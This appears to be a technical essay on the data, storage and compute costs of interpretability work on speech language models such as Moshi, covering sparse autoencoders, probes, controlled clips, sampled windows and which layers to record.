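Here a(t) is how strongly the encoder activates the feature at position t, and h(t) is the value the decoder uses. When λ is close to 0, the feature follows the current token, and when λ is close to 1, the feature changes slowly and retains its earlier values. In the text models, most features became fast during training and a small group became slow. Earlier feature activations also helped to reconstruct later vectors in standard SAEs, but not when the earlier activations came from shuffled documents.

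Both teams tested only text models. In speech, slow features might capture the speaker or background noise while fast ones capture individual sounds, but nobody seems to have tested this.

These SAEs also change how much storage and compute is needed, because a researcher can no longer shuffle every vector separately. Bhalla and colleagues shuffle pairs of neighbours, and Luo and colleagues train on unbroken runs of 256 tokens. That many tokens cover 79 seconds of speech in a transcript, 20 seconds in Moshi and five seconds at 50 positions a second. To learn features that last for the same stretch of conversation, a researcher needs runs with 3.8 times as many tokens in Moshi as in text. Deleting redundant neighbours does not help a researcher study how long a feature lasts.

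### The same words in a thousand voices

Because audio tokens carry redundant information, the ratio of audio to text tokens probably overstates the extra storage and compute that speech needs. But speech also contains voices, emotions and background noise that a transcript leaves out, so finding all its features may require more words of speech than of text.

A recording of 1,000 people each saying "please turn off the kitchen lights" would last about 33 minutes and produce 25,000 vectors per layer in Moshi. An audiobook excerpt of the same length, read by a single narrator, would produce the same number of vectors and take the same compute and storage. But the excerpt would contain about 6,500 text tokens in one voice, while the first recording would repeat the same seven text tokens in a thousand voices.

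The recording of a thousand voices reading the same sentence is nearly useless for studying how a model represents the meanings of words, because a text model that processed each copy separately would compute the same seven vectors a thousand times. The audiobook is nearly useless for studying how a model represents voices. Counting vectors or hours does not measure this difference in usefulness.

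Some evidence suggests that sound needs more features than text. Aparin and colleagues used recordings of people saying the letters of the alphabet and deleted SAE features until a classifier could no longer recognise the letter A. This took 1,152 of the 6,144 features, or 19%, whereas they report that deleting tens of features can remove a concept such as gender or occupation from text. The comparison is rough because a vowel and an occupation are very different concepts. The CosyVoice3 SAEs also reconstructed speech positions less well than text positions in most layers. If sound does need a larger dictionary, it will probably need more data as well.

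Simple properties of sound seem to need far less audio. Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, used only about 31 hours of music to train SAEs on the compressed representations that music generators work with. Simple classifiers then predicted pitch from the SAE features with 75 to 87% accuracy, choosing among 66 options. They did worse on loudness (17 to 63%) and timbre (17 to 46%), each with 20 options.

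Pitch changes constantly, so an hour of music contains many examples of common notes. A speaker's accent stays much the same throughout a recording, so an hour with one speaker gives 45,000 Moshi vectors but only one example of an accent. The hours of audio needed therefore depend on how often the property changes. This may be why 1,400 hours were enough for most of the late-layer speech features in Aparin and colleagues' SAEs to settle, though that result is little evidence about rare accents.

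Rare sounds and words are another problem for comparisons by token count. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears half as often as the most common, and the third a third as often. *Rethinking Speech Codecs* (2026) reports that audio tokens from several codecs depart clearly from this pattern, so a million audio tokens may not include rare items as often as a million text tokens do. This result applies to the codes fed into a model, not to its activation vectors, so its effect on SAEs is uncertain.

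### Which unit suits which question

The right unit depends on the research question. The ratios below compare Moshi with a text model of the same size.

| Research question | What to keep equal | Cost of speech relative to text |
|---|---|---|
| How well does an SAE reconstruct speech vectors compared with text vectors? | Number of vectors | The same |
| What happens inside the model during a given conversation? | Hours, including silence | 3.8 times in continuous speech, about 5.6 with ordinary pauses |
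| How does the model represent words and their meanings? | Number and variety of utterances | 3.8 times for harvesting, possibly much less for SAE training in late layers |
| How does the model represent voices, accents or emotions? | Number of speakers, or of separate occurrences | No ratio |

When the comparison counts words, the lower training compute depends on whether a researcher can remove redundant vectors without losing features. The merging experiments make this plausible in late layers, but they tested only whether models still produced the right output, not whether an SAE would find the same features.

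An audio-to-text ratio can't be calculated for voices because a transcript doesn't contain them. Adding 1,000 hours from one speaker would take as much storage and compute as adding an hour from each of 1,000 speakers, but only the second would add many new voices. A study of accents therefore has to report how many speakers, hours and vectors it used.

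## Using short controlled clips

Controlled clips are short recordings that differ in one property, while the researcher keeps everything else as constant as possible. A speech synthesiser could read "please turn off the kitchen lights" and "please turn off the bathroom lights" in the same voice, at the same speed and with no background noise. Any difference between the two sets of activation vectors should come from the changed word and its effect on the words after it. For a pair of two-second clips, all 32 layers of Moshi produce about 13 megabytes of vectors in total.

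Short clips reduce storage and compute because the model has fewer positions to process. Control also reduces the number of recordings a researcher needs. Suppose the researcher computes one number from each clip, such as a probe's score, and this number has variance σ² for reasons unrelated to the property under study. The average difference over n pairs of clips has a variance of

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

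where ρ is the correlation between the two clips of a pair. For unrelated recordings ρ is 0. If sharing a voice, speed and sentence raises it to 0.9, a tenth as many pairs give the same precision.

Short controlled clips suit probes and direct comparisons, but not training an SAE, which needs many varied recordings. Collecting a billion vectors from Moshi would take 40 million two-second clips, and a few hundred clips would give fewer vectors than a typical SAE has features. Clips are more useful once an SAE exists, because a researcher can run a pair of clips through it and see which features differ.

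### A hidden transcript in 282 prompts

Sternberg and colleagues used controlled clips to find the written words in the middle layers of their speech models. They also tested whether the models predict the next word. Ordinary recordings rarely have only one correct next word, so the researchers wrote 282 short prompts that do, such as "The capital of France is". The prompts include 58 sums, 35 opposites and 30 capital cities. Kokoro-82M, a small speech synthesiser, converted them to speech, and Whisper located the word boundaries.

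The researchers decoded the activations with the logit lens, probes and the latent lens. For the latent lens, they ran the same model on written text and averaged its vectors for each word at each layer. They then ranked the words by how closely their average vectors matched the direction of a given speech vector. This method can find words that the logit lens misses.

They counted a word as found if it was among a method's top ten candidates at any position within the spoken word, in any layer. This rule is generous because a typical word spans six speech tokens and their main model has 28 layers, which gives a method 168 chances. To see how often the rule succeeds by luck, the researchers applied it to other words of similar frequency. These counted as found 15% of the time with the latent lens and 9% with the probes, compared with 68% and 88% for the words actually spoken.

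In that model, the logit lens favoured speech units in the first two layers, text tokens from there to about layer 25, and speech units again at the end. The middle layers also contained predictions of what would follow. During the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens showed "London", which was not in the audio. Across the prompts, the correct answer was among the top ten candidates 42% of the time.

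Because the prompts stay the same, researchers can use them to compare many models. Sternberg and colleagues trained versions of the model without starting from a pretrained text model, or without using sequences that mix speech and text. Using the logit lens, they found fewer than 6% of the spoken words in each of these versions, compared with 62% in the original. They also made pairs of sentences, such as "The color of a banana is yellow" and "The color of a banana is red", and checked which sentence each model gave the higher probability. Models with more recognisable transcripts tended to give the true sentence the higher probability, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The researchers note that this doesn't prove the models use the transcript. Testing that would require altering the transcript inside a model and checking whether its answers change.

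### What the prompts and the probes cost

*Slamming* (Maimon, Elmakies and Adi, 2025), which describes the training software, gives the speech tokeniser's rate as 25 Hz. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) describes the model as built on Llama-3.2-3B, a text model with 28 layers and vectors of 3,072 numbers. If each prompt lasts two seconds, the 282 prompts take up 14,100 positions. At 16 bits per number, storing one vector per position takes 87 MB for one layer and 2.4 GB for all 28.

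The true figure may be somewhat lower. *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (Maimon, Hassid and colleagues, 2025) lists 50,000 hours of audiobooks as 3.5 billion tokens, or about 19 a second, perhaps because the software merges repeated units. At that rate, the prompts would take up 1.9 GB. Either way, an H100 could process them all in under half a second.

Training the probes took 350 times as many positions as the prompts contained, because each probe had to choose among at least 10,000 tokens and the training data had to include examples of them. Sternberg and colleagues trained two probes for each layer, one for the current word and one for the next, on 5 million positions from People's Speech, a collection of real recordings. At 25 positions a second, that is 56 hours of audio, and storing the vectors would take 31 GB for one layer or 860 GB for all 28. The logit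 lens needs no training, and the latent lens needs only written text.

Probes for simpler properties can learn from much less data. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Whisper's encoder to tell four English accents apart. They used 2,400 recordings, averaged the activations for each over time into one vector per layer, and reached 97% accuracy. At 1,280 numbers per vector, the training set takes only 6 megabytes per layer. But these were real recordings, in which accent can vary with the microphone or the room, so a probe may achieve high accuracy partly by recognising the recording conditions.

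Whisper also limits the savings from short clips because it pads every recording to 30 seconds. Even a one-word clip produces 1,500 encoder vectors per layer, so the researcher has to discard the padding or average the vectors to save space.

In another experiment, Glazer and colleagues used synthesised sentences that each contained one unexpected word, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of 700 sentences. They then replaced the activations of one component at a time with activations recorded from white noise. In 130 of the 153 cases, doing this to at least one encoder component made Whisper write the spoken word. This suggests that the encoder, which many researchers had assumed handles only sound, also contributes expectations about meaning. Such cases would be hard to collect from ordinary recordings,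 where the errors would rarely involve only a single word.

### From synthesised prompts to natural speech

Sternberg and colleagues repeated their test on 2,100 natural utterances, 300 from each of seven collections. The table shows how often each method found the correct word among its top ten candidates in the official Llama-based model.

| Method | Current word, prompts | Current word, natural speech | Next word, prompts | Next word, natural speech |
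|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 71.7% | 23.9% | 27.1% |
| Latent lens | 68.1% | 40.3% | 41.2% | 20.0% |
| Probe | 87.7% | 89.4% | 30.6% | 57.4% |

All three methods still find the spoken word in natural speech far more often than they find other words of similar frequency, so the main finding holds. The effect sizes carry over less well. The latent lens looks better than the logit lens on the prompts but does much worse on natural speech. This reversal depends on the model. In a model based on Qwen2.5, the latent lens stayed slightly ahead on natural speech.

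Some of the latent lens's decline may come from the vocabulary rather than the sound. Its success rate on the comparison words also fell, from 15% on the prompts to 6% on natural speech, which suggests that the prompts contained easier words. The results varied between collections, from 25% on spoken Wikipedia articles to 76% on VCTK, a collection of read sentences. The probes may have gained on next words because they had trained on People's Speech, where they found 71% of next words, compared with 39 to 58% in the other six collections.

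The prompts and the natural recordings differ in wording, speakers and sound quality, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Having several people record the same 282 sentences would separate the effect of the words from the effect of the voice.

Results from a single synthetic voice may also not hold for other voices. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues trained a model only on synthesised speech in one voice and tested whether it preferred story endings that fit the topic. It chose correctly 81% of the time when the test used the same voice, but 72% with four other voices. A model trained on both real and synthesised speech scored about 82% on both tests. Using several voices in a set of clips is a precaution that takes little storage. Four voices would raise the total for the 282 prompts to about 10 GB.

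### Two copies of Moshi in conversation

Isolated prompts can't show how two speakers coordinate. To study coordination under controlled conditions, Riera and colleagues connected two copies of Moshi so that each received the other's audio codes directly. A recorded prompt at the start made one copy an agent and the other a customer asking for a medical appointment.

The researchers replaced codes at random as they passed between the copies, at four noise levels. They used either the original Moshi or a fine-tuned version in each role, for four pairings. They also varied how readily each copy spoke by lowering the probability of the padding token it produces when silent, with three settings per copy and therefore nine combinations. Running every condition with 20 random seeds gives 4 × 4 × 9 × 20 = 2,880 conversations of 100 seconds, or 80 hours.

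Saving only the final backbone layer reduces storage from about 1.9 TB to 59 GB, but the smaller dataset can't show which layer the coordination arises in. The researchers leave that question to future work.

To measure how closely the two copies' activations matched, the researchers used centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two copies' vectors, with one row per frame, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of vectors differ only by rotation and overall size.

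Without noise, the score peaked at about 0.5 on average and reached 0.8 in some conversations. When the researchers shifted one copy far forward or back in time, a score of 0.25 remained, which probably reflects the shared pace of the conversation. With heavy noise, the score stayed below 0.1. It also fell when the researchers made the copies more likely to speak.

CKA is a poor measure for very short clips because it gives high scores even to unrelated data. For unrelated random vectors with n frames and d numbers per frame, the expected score is about d / (n + d). With Moshi's 4,096 numbers per frame, that is 0.77 for a 100-second conversation and 0.99 for a two-second clip. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which reduces the bias, and the scores below 0.1 under heavy noise show that the bias was small in these conversations. A researcher comparing two-second clips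 would still need a corrected version of the measure.

Riera and colleagues also trained probes to predict, up to about two seconds ahead, the end of a stretch of speech and whether the same speaker would continue after a pause or the other would take over. The probes were small recurrent networks, which process the vectors in order and can retain information from earlier ones. They predicted both events better than chance from either the speaker's or the listener's activations. Noise between the copies made the predictions worse, while fine-tuning made little difference.

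The researchers consider the predictions optimistic because they stayed above chance even at the longest delays. In short conversations with the same prompt, a probe could base its predictions on the shared timing rather than the model's plans. For example, if the agent's greeting nearly always ends after three seconds, a recurrent network can learn to count frames. Each probe was trained on 32 conversations, or 53 minutes of audio, and the eight test conversations had the same opening. A useful check would be to train another probe only on the time since the start of the conversation. Any advantage over that probe would have to come from the activations.

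### What a short recording leaves out

A probe trained on isolated clips may stop working later in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in text models in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from false answers to general yes-or-no questions, then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. After a few turns, the probe classified factual answers about that topic as false and false ones as factual, though it still mostly classified answers about basic science correctly.

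The same happened with a conversation about chakras, in which the model ends up calling itself a god. Adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that SAE features may not keep the same meaning throughout a conversation either.

These results come from text, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a speech model. They also don't show that time alone causes the change. A few turns were enough, while science fiction stories had much less effect, and the researchers think the cause is the role the model is playing. Adding a short exchange before each clip might reveal some of these changes without an hour of recording. Model size also matters, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma hardly changed, so a test that saves compute by using a small speech model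 could miss the problem.

Other questions do require long recordings. *MOSS-TTSD* (2026) describes a model that generates spoken dialogue for up to five speakers and was trained on contexts of up to an hour. Isolated two-second clips can't show whether its activations for a speaker in minute 55 still match those from minute 1, or how a model retrieves a name that the user mentioned ten minutes earlier.

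Rare events are a more mixed case. If an event happens on average r times an hour, the probability of recording at least one in T hours is

1 − e^(−rT)

Eighty hours of recording have a 55% chance of containing an event that happens once in 100 hours of conversation. The 282 prompts last about nine minutes and have a 0.16% chance. But if the researcher already knows what the event is, such as a particular rare word, a synthesiser can produce a thousand examples in different voices, and clips then need by far the least storage and compute of any method. Clips miss events that nobody thought to include, such as an unexpected change of voice or a sudden failure to stop talking.

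### Sampling windows from long conversations

One compromise is to let the model process a whole conversation but save only short windows. A 20-second window every four minutes comes to five minutes of audio per hour. For all 32 layers of Moshi, this reduces storage from 11.8 GB to about 1 GB.

The compute for harvesting hardly changes, because the vectors in a window depend on what came before. Each of Moshi's layers attends to only the last four minutes, but over 32 layers information can travel up to 128 minutes. The researcher therefore has to run the model from the beginning to get the exact vectors for minute 50, since starting at minute 46 would give only an approximation.

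Processing the earlier conversation takes little GPU time if the recording already exists. Based on operation counts for Moshi's backbone, an H100 needs about three seconds to process an hour of recorded audio. For 1,000 windows of 20 seconds, each from a random point in a different hour-long conversation, the model has to process about 500 hours of earlier audio to produce 5.6 hours of saved activations. This takes around 25 minutes on one H100, and the activations take up 66 GB. Saving activations for all the processed audio would take about 6 TB.

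A researcher can also play controlled clips at a chosen point in a long conversation. The model processes the first 50 minutes once, and the researcher saves the keys and values that its attention heads would use next, which take about 1.6 GB for Moshi's four-minute window. Each of the 282 prompts can then start from that saved state, without processing the 50 minutes again. Running the same prompts at minute 1 and minute 50 would show whether a probe still works later in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues similarly asked the same questions at several points in a conversation. In their experiments, conversations written by another model had similar effects to the model's own, so a researcher may be able to use one scripted recording to test several models.

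Researchers can therefore use windows to measure gradual change, which partly addresses the objection about memory. A window at minute 14 may show that the model has retrieved a name, but if the user said it at minute 12, the vectors from that moment may be missing. If the researcher keeps the audio codes and text for the full conversation, which take up about 1.1 megabytes an hour, they can go back and record those vectors. Random windows are unlikely to catch rare events. If they cover a twelfth of each conversation, they miss about eleven-twelfths of brief events, unless the researcher can use some other signal to place them.

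## Analysing only the language-model backbone, or only some of its layers

Clips and windows reduce the number of positions a researcher records. Researchers can also record less at each position. Many save only the backbone's residual stream and skip the codec, the depth transformer that picks the audio codes, and the network that produces the waveform. The storage totals for Moshi given so far already assume this. A stricter version keeps only a few of the backbone's layers, or just one.

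### How much each restriction saves

For each frame, the 32 layers of Moshi's backbone compute 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. In a live conversation, the depth transformer runs eight steps per frame, which adds 6 × 1,024 × 8 = 49,152 numbers. Analysing only the backbone therefore reduces the total by about 27%. When Moshi simulates a whole dialogue, it also predicts the user's codes, so the depth transformer runs 16 steps per frame and the reduction is 43%.

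Analysing only some of the backbone's layers saves far more. The totals in the table are calculated rather than measured, assuming eight steps per frame and 16 bits per number.

| What the researcher records | Numbers per frame | Storage for one hour | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone and depth transformer | 180,224 | 16.2 GB | none |
| Backbone, all 32 layers | 131,072 | 11.8 GB | 27% |
| Backbone, every fourth layer | 32,768 | 2.9 GB | 82% |
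| Backbone, three layers | 12,288 | 1.1 GB | 93% |
| Backbone, one layer | 4,096 | 0.37 GB | 98% |

Recording the codec as well would increase the figure in the first row. Mimi contains two small transformers, one before the codebooks and one after, each with 8 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. If they run at 25 positions a second, they add 16,384 numbers per frame, and recording only the backbone then saves a third. Mimi's convolutions would add more, because the sequence still has 6,000 positions a second after the first shortening step.

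The depth transformer produces more vectors per frame than the backbone does, 48 compared with 32. An SAE for one depth-transformer layer would get eight training examples from each frame. But Défossez and colleagues gave the depth transformer largely separate weights for each codebook, so vectors from different steps may not share features, and a researcher might need a separate SAE for each step.

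Skipping parts of the model can also save compute. When a researcher feeds Moshi a finished recording, the backbone gets its next input from the recording's codes, so neither the depth transformer nor the waveform network has to run. Based on the depth transformer's dimensions, its eight steps take roughly a tenth as many operations as the backbone. If Moshi generates its own speech, the depth transformer has to run, because the backbone's next input includes the codes that the depth transformer produces.

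If the recordings are already finished, a researcher who needs only one layer can also stop the model at that layer. Collecting a billion vectors from layer 16 would take about half of the 17 H100 hours that the full backbone needs. Training one SAE would bring the total to about 13 hours, compared with 140 for all 32 layers.

### Choosing which layers to keep

Researchers studying text models often work with a single layer. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses an SAE that Goodfire trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE has 65,536 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers, the same dimensions as the Moshi example. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs for every fourth, sixth or eighth layer of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B from layer 2 to layer 26, which gives sets of seven, five and four layers.

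Analysing layers spaced apart makes sense because each layer adds to the running vector rather than replacing it, so neighbouring layers share much of their content. *ReSAE* uses this overlap by predicting each selected layer's vector from an earlier one with a linear formula, then training the SAE on the part the formula doesn't predict.

Some projects do keep every layer. *DyaPlex* (Nagano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates gestures to accompany a conversation. It draws on PersonaPlex, which has the same 32 layers and vector length as Moshi. Each of the gesture model's 32 layers reads the residual stream of the matching PersonaPlex layer, so that the model can use intermediate representations as well as the final one. The researchers computed these residual streams in advance for their training data, 3,435 hours of conversation between pairs of people. At 16 bits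 per number, one pass over those hours produces about 41 terabytes, compared with 1.3 terabytes for a single layer. Removing the connection to the speech model made the gestures much less realistic, but the researchers didn't report a version that used fewer layers, so the benefit of recording all 32 is unknown.

In speech encoders, distant layers have few features in common. Aparin and colleagues matched features between layers of HuBERT, using the same test as for their halfway SAEs. Only 92 of the 6,144 features in layer 1 had a match in the later layer they compared it with. For layer 10, the figure was 1,466. Some of this mismatch comes from the SAEs, because even two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starts don't learn all the same features. But those pairs shared 419 features in layer 1 and 4,295 in layer 10, several times as many as the different layers did. An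 SAE trained on one layer of HuBERT is therefore not a reliable way to identify the features of another.

### One speech backbone, layer by layer

*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much the choice of layer can change the findings. The paper studies CosyVoice3, whose backbone is Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small text model that Alibaba adapted to generate speech codes. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features at several layers, using recordings from Emilia, a large speech dataset.

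At 16 bits per number, the 250 million training positions take up 448 GB for one layer. The whole backbone would take 10.8 TB if it has 24 layers, as the appendix states. The main text gives 28, but the researchers call layer 23 the final one, which fits 24 layers counted from zero.

For each feature, the researchers found the 20 positions where it was most active. They classed it as an audio feature if at least 80% of these were speech positions, as a text feature if at most 20% were, and as mixed otherwise.

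| Layer | Audio features | Text features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.1% | 12.3% | 42.6% |
| 20 | 74.3% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| 23 | 14.3% | 83.1% | 2.6% |

The share of mixed features, which respond to both text and speech, peaked at 47.3% at layer 12 and was still 40.9% at layer 14. By layer 16, audio features made up 76.1% of the dictionary. A researcher who recorded only layer 20 would conclude that the model handles text and speech with almost separate sets of features, and would miss that nearly half the features at layer 12 are mixed.

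The jump in text features at layer 23 may not be real. The researchers' sequences for this layer were much shorter than for the others and consisted largely of text positions, which they take as a sign that the last layer returns to a representation closer to text. But every layer of a transformer has the same number of positions, so the shorter sequences suggest that vectors were recorded or selected differently for this layer. If the data for this layer contained few speech positions, few features could have counted as audio.

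The SAEs' explained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that they reproduce, was 0.97 to 0.99 in layers 0 to 8 and fell to 0.82 at layer 20. Text positions scored 0.065 higher than speech positions at layer 16 and 0.080 higher at layer 20, while speech was slightly ahead at layer 4. The SAEs therefore reproduce speech least accurately in the layers with the most audio features. Every layer had the same dictionary size and the same limit of 50 active features, so a higher limit in the late layers might narrow the gap.

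The labels were less reliable for audio features than for text features, and least reliable for mixed features. Labels for mixed features scored 0.56 at layer 20, and guessing would score 0.5. The order was the same at the other layers tested. Some mixed features are clear, such as one for the word "middle" in both written and spoken form, but many seem to combine several properties. The scores may be too high, because the same model wrote the labels and judged them.

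### What a single layer would have missed

The CosyVoice3 researchers also trained probes to distinguish laughter, emotional speech and accented speech from neutral speech. From layer 8 onward, a probe on the whole residual stream vector scored at least 0.998 on all three, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They then tested how well a single SAE feature could make the same distinctions.

| Layer | Laughter, whole vector | Laughter, one feature | Emotion, one feature | Accent, one feature |
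|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.885 | 0.508 | 0.507 | 0.510 |
| 4 | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0.886 | 0.762 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.763 | 0.925 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.927 | 0.923 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.835 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.695 | 0.887 | 0.789 |
| 23 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.856 | 0.836 |

Layer 20, which the researchers chose for their most detailed analysis, is worse than every layer except the first for finding laughter with one feature. Someone who studied only layer 20 could conclude that the model spreads laughter over many features, although one feature at layer 16 is nearly enough to identify it. Accent is easiest to isolate at layers 8 and 12, and emotion at layers 12 and 16, so no single layer is best for all three.

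The near-perfect scores for whole vectors warrant some caution. None of the laughter, emotional or accented clips came from the same collection as the neutral speech, so a probe could partly have learned to recognise the recording conditions. Two of the eleven accents also had only one speaker each.

These probes need far less data than an SAE. The researchers used one vector per clip, so 1,000 clips take up 43 megabytes for all 24 layers. A researcher can record every layer for a small labelled set, find the layers where a property is easiest to isolate, and collect the hundreds of millions of vectors for an SAE only from those layers. This works only for properties the researcher can name in advance. Finding the best single feature also requires SAEs at every layer. Probes on whole vectors don't require SAEs, but here they reached their maximum too early to distinguish between the later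 layers.

Even so, the features at layer 20 could still be used to control the voice. The researchers adjusted one feature at a time while the model read ten texts in 40 voices, and used separate classifiers to judge the sound. One feature raised the estimated probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791. Adjusting another in one direction raised the estimated probability that the speaker was male from 0.629 to 0.944, and adjusting it in the other direction lowered it to 0.063. A third changed the speed of speech. So a single layer can be enough to change a property of the voice, even if that property is easier to find in another layer.

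Du and colleagues also found emotional features in a single layer of the IndexTTS2 backbone, layer 16. They had the model read the same text in the same voice with and without an emotion, and looked for features that were active only with the emotion. All six features they selected for anger were active in every angry sample and in none of the matching neutral ones. Strengthening one emotion-related feature raised average pitch by 23 Hz and made the speech louder without changing its length.

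Twenty listeners rated how well the speech conveyed the intended emotion on a scale from 0 to 5. Speech scored 3.22 after strengthening the six selected features and 1.82 after strengthening six random ones. A simpler method, which adds the average difference between emotional and neutral vectors, scored 3.10. This method needs no SAE, and it needs almost no storage because software can update the averages as the model runs. The SAE's main advantage is that it separates components such as pitch, so researchers can study each one individually.

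### What the backbone contains about a voice

CosyVoice3 and IndexTTS2 only read text aloud. A conversational model also has to process the user's voice, and Moshi's backbone retains much of it. Its input includes all eight user codes, so it receives everything the codec preserves about the voice. The table gives the error rates of the speaker classifiers that Kuzmin and colleagues trained at three depths in Moshi and in two versions of SALM-Duplex. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

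| Model and input | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, discrete codes | 7.3% | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| SALM-Duplex, discrete codes | 7.5% | 14.0% | 20.1% |
| SALM-Duplex, continuous vectors | 24.6% | 28.6% | 32.1% |

Any of these layers would do for studying speaker identity in Moshi. In SALM-Duplex, the first layer is the best choice, and studying only the last would greatly underestimate how much information the model carries about the speaker. The encoder matters even more than the layer. SALM-Duplex's original encoder, which produces continuous vectors, started as part of a speech recogniser, and its training favoured information about words over information about voices. The discrete encoder was trained to reconstruct sound accurately, which requires preserving the speaker's voice.

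The researchers used audiobook recordings, so the error rates may differ for spontaneous conversation. A stronger classifier could also recover more than theirs did.

A classifier might use pitch and microphone quality to recognise a speaker from the vectors, even if the backbone doesn't represent speaker identity itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that speaker identity correlates with general acoustic properties, which may explain some earlier probing results. The study therefore also tests the opposite direction, by trying to reconstruct the model's vectors from known properties. If the backbone represents only acoustic properties, a researcher should expect to find features for the sounds that distinguish speakers, but no feature for the speaker.

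Moshi's own voice depends more on the depth transformer, which a backbone-only analysis leaves out. The depth transformer picks all eight audio codes, including the semantic one, and the backbone's vector influences these choices without fully determining them. If Moshi pronounces a word oddly or its voice briefly changes, the cause may be in the depth transformer.

The codes that the depth transformer picks at one step become part of the backbone's input at the next, 80 milliseconds later. A recording of the backbone therefore shows its state before each choice and the effect afterwards, but not how the depth transformer made the choice.

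A researcher can run the depth transformer later with little extra compute. Within each frame, it uses only the backbone's last vector and the tokens already chosen for that frame. A researcher who has saved the last layer, the codes and the text can therefore rerun it on any frame without running the backbone again. Someone who saves only layer 16 has to run the upper half of the backbone first, which also requires the vectors from earlier positions. Saving the last layer as well as a middle one is therefore a useful precaution.

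### Sparse autoencoders on the codec

Storage is little reason to leave out the codec. After the codebooks, Mimi represents each frame of one voice as a vector of 512 numbers. These vectors take 46 megabytes per hour of audio, and a researcher who has saved the codes can rebuild them instead of storing them. The decision depends more on whether the codec has features worth studying.

Aparin and colleagues dropped EnCodec because its features weren't sparse enough, and Paek and colleagues had similar difficulty with it. Across their settings, between 55% and 95% of the SAE features for EnCodec were inactive at a time, compared with more than 99% for another codec, WavTokenizer. Even at 95%, about 100 features are active in a dictionary of 2,048, and about 800 in one of 16,384. EnCodec's vectors have only 128 numbers, so describing a vector with that many features is hardly simpler than using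 the vector itself.

The result from Aparin and colleagues is a reason not to expect a short list of recognisable features from EnCodec, but its features still contained usable information. Simple classifiers identified loudness with 56 to 63% accuracy from EnCodec's features, compared with at most 49% from those of the other two models. Paek and colleagues could also change the pitch, loudness or brightness of a chord through EnCodec's features while leaving the other properties largely unchanged.

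Other codecs are easier to break down into features. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* averaged each recording's codec vectors, trained SAEs on the averages and used the features to distinguish American from British accents. The baseline was a classifier that used the averages directly. With the strictest limit on active features, the accuracy score fell 16 to 20 points below this baseline for EnCodec at 6 kilobits a second, but only 6 to 10 points for Mimi. At 1.5 kilobits a second, EnCodec lost only 7 to 10 points. The paper suggests that having fewer codebooks makes the accent easier to isolate.

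EnCodec's poor result may partly come from how the study limited the number of active features. The limit was 5% of the vector's length, which is 7 features for EnCodec and 26 for Mimi. The averages contain no information about timing, so the study can't show whether Mimi has a feature for a particular vowel or a moment of laughter.

Mimi's averages scored 89% on this task without an SAE, so much of the accent information is already present before the backbone. If a researcher finds an accent feature in the backbone, comparing it with the codec can show whether the backbone has combined several sounds into a more general feature or has only passed on the codec's information. This comparison requires the saved codes but does not require recording the codec's internal layers.

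### Which questions suit a backbone recording

Analysing only the backbone, or only some of its layers, works best for questions about the meaning of words. Moshi's text tokens come straight from the backbone, and Sternberg and colleagues found written words in the middle layers of similar models. A few layers spaced through the backbone, including some from the middle, should be enough to answer most such questions, with about a tenth of the storage needed for the full backbone.

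Refusal should also be visible in the backbone. Défossez and colleagues trained Moshi on generated conversations in which the user makes unethical requests and Moshi declines. Because the backbone produces the words of a refusal, whatever causes the refusal has to affect the backbone's vectors before Moshi speaks. No published study seems to have located refusal in Moshi, so a researcher would first have to find the right layer. Recording all 32 layers for 1,000 two-second requests takes 6.6 GB, which is small enough to make the search practical. If Moshi answers a distorted recording of a request it would otherwise refuse, the researcher should also compare the recording's codes with those of a clear version, in case the codec has changed the words.

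The backbone is a good place to study turn-taking because it controls when Moshi starts to speak. Défossez and colleagues report that forcing the end-of-padding token in the text stream makes Moshi start talking immediately. Riera and colleagues predicted speaker changes from the last layer alone. That layer is enough to test whether the model anticipates a change, but finding where the anticipation arises requires analysing several layers.

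Researchers studying the user's tone of voice need to choose layers more carefully. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026) reports how well probes on three audio-language models identified the emotion in the voice and the sentiment of the words. In the base models, accuracy for the voice fell in deeper layers while accuracy for the words rose. A researcher who recorded only a late layer could wrongly conclude that the model had barely encoded the tone. Fine-tuning raised accuracy for the voice most where it had been lowest, so the best layer may change with further training.

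The models use information about tone. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) identified individual neurons that respond to particular emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Switching off the neurons for one emotion made the models worse at recognising that emotion and affected their recognition of other emotions much less. A residual stream recording can show that information about tone is present, but it contains only the combined output of many neurons, so finding individual neurons requires recording inside the layers.

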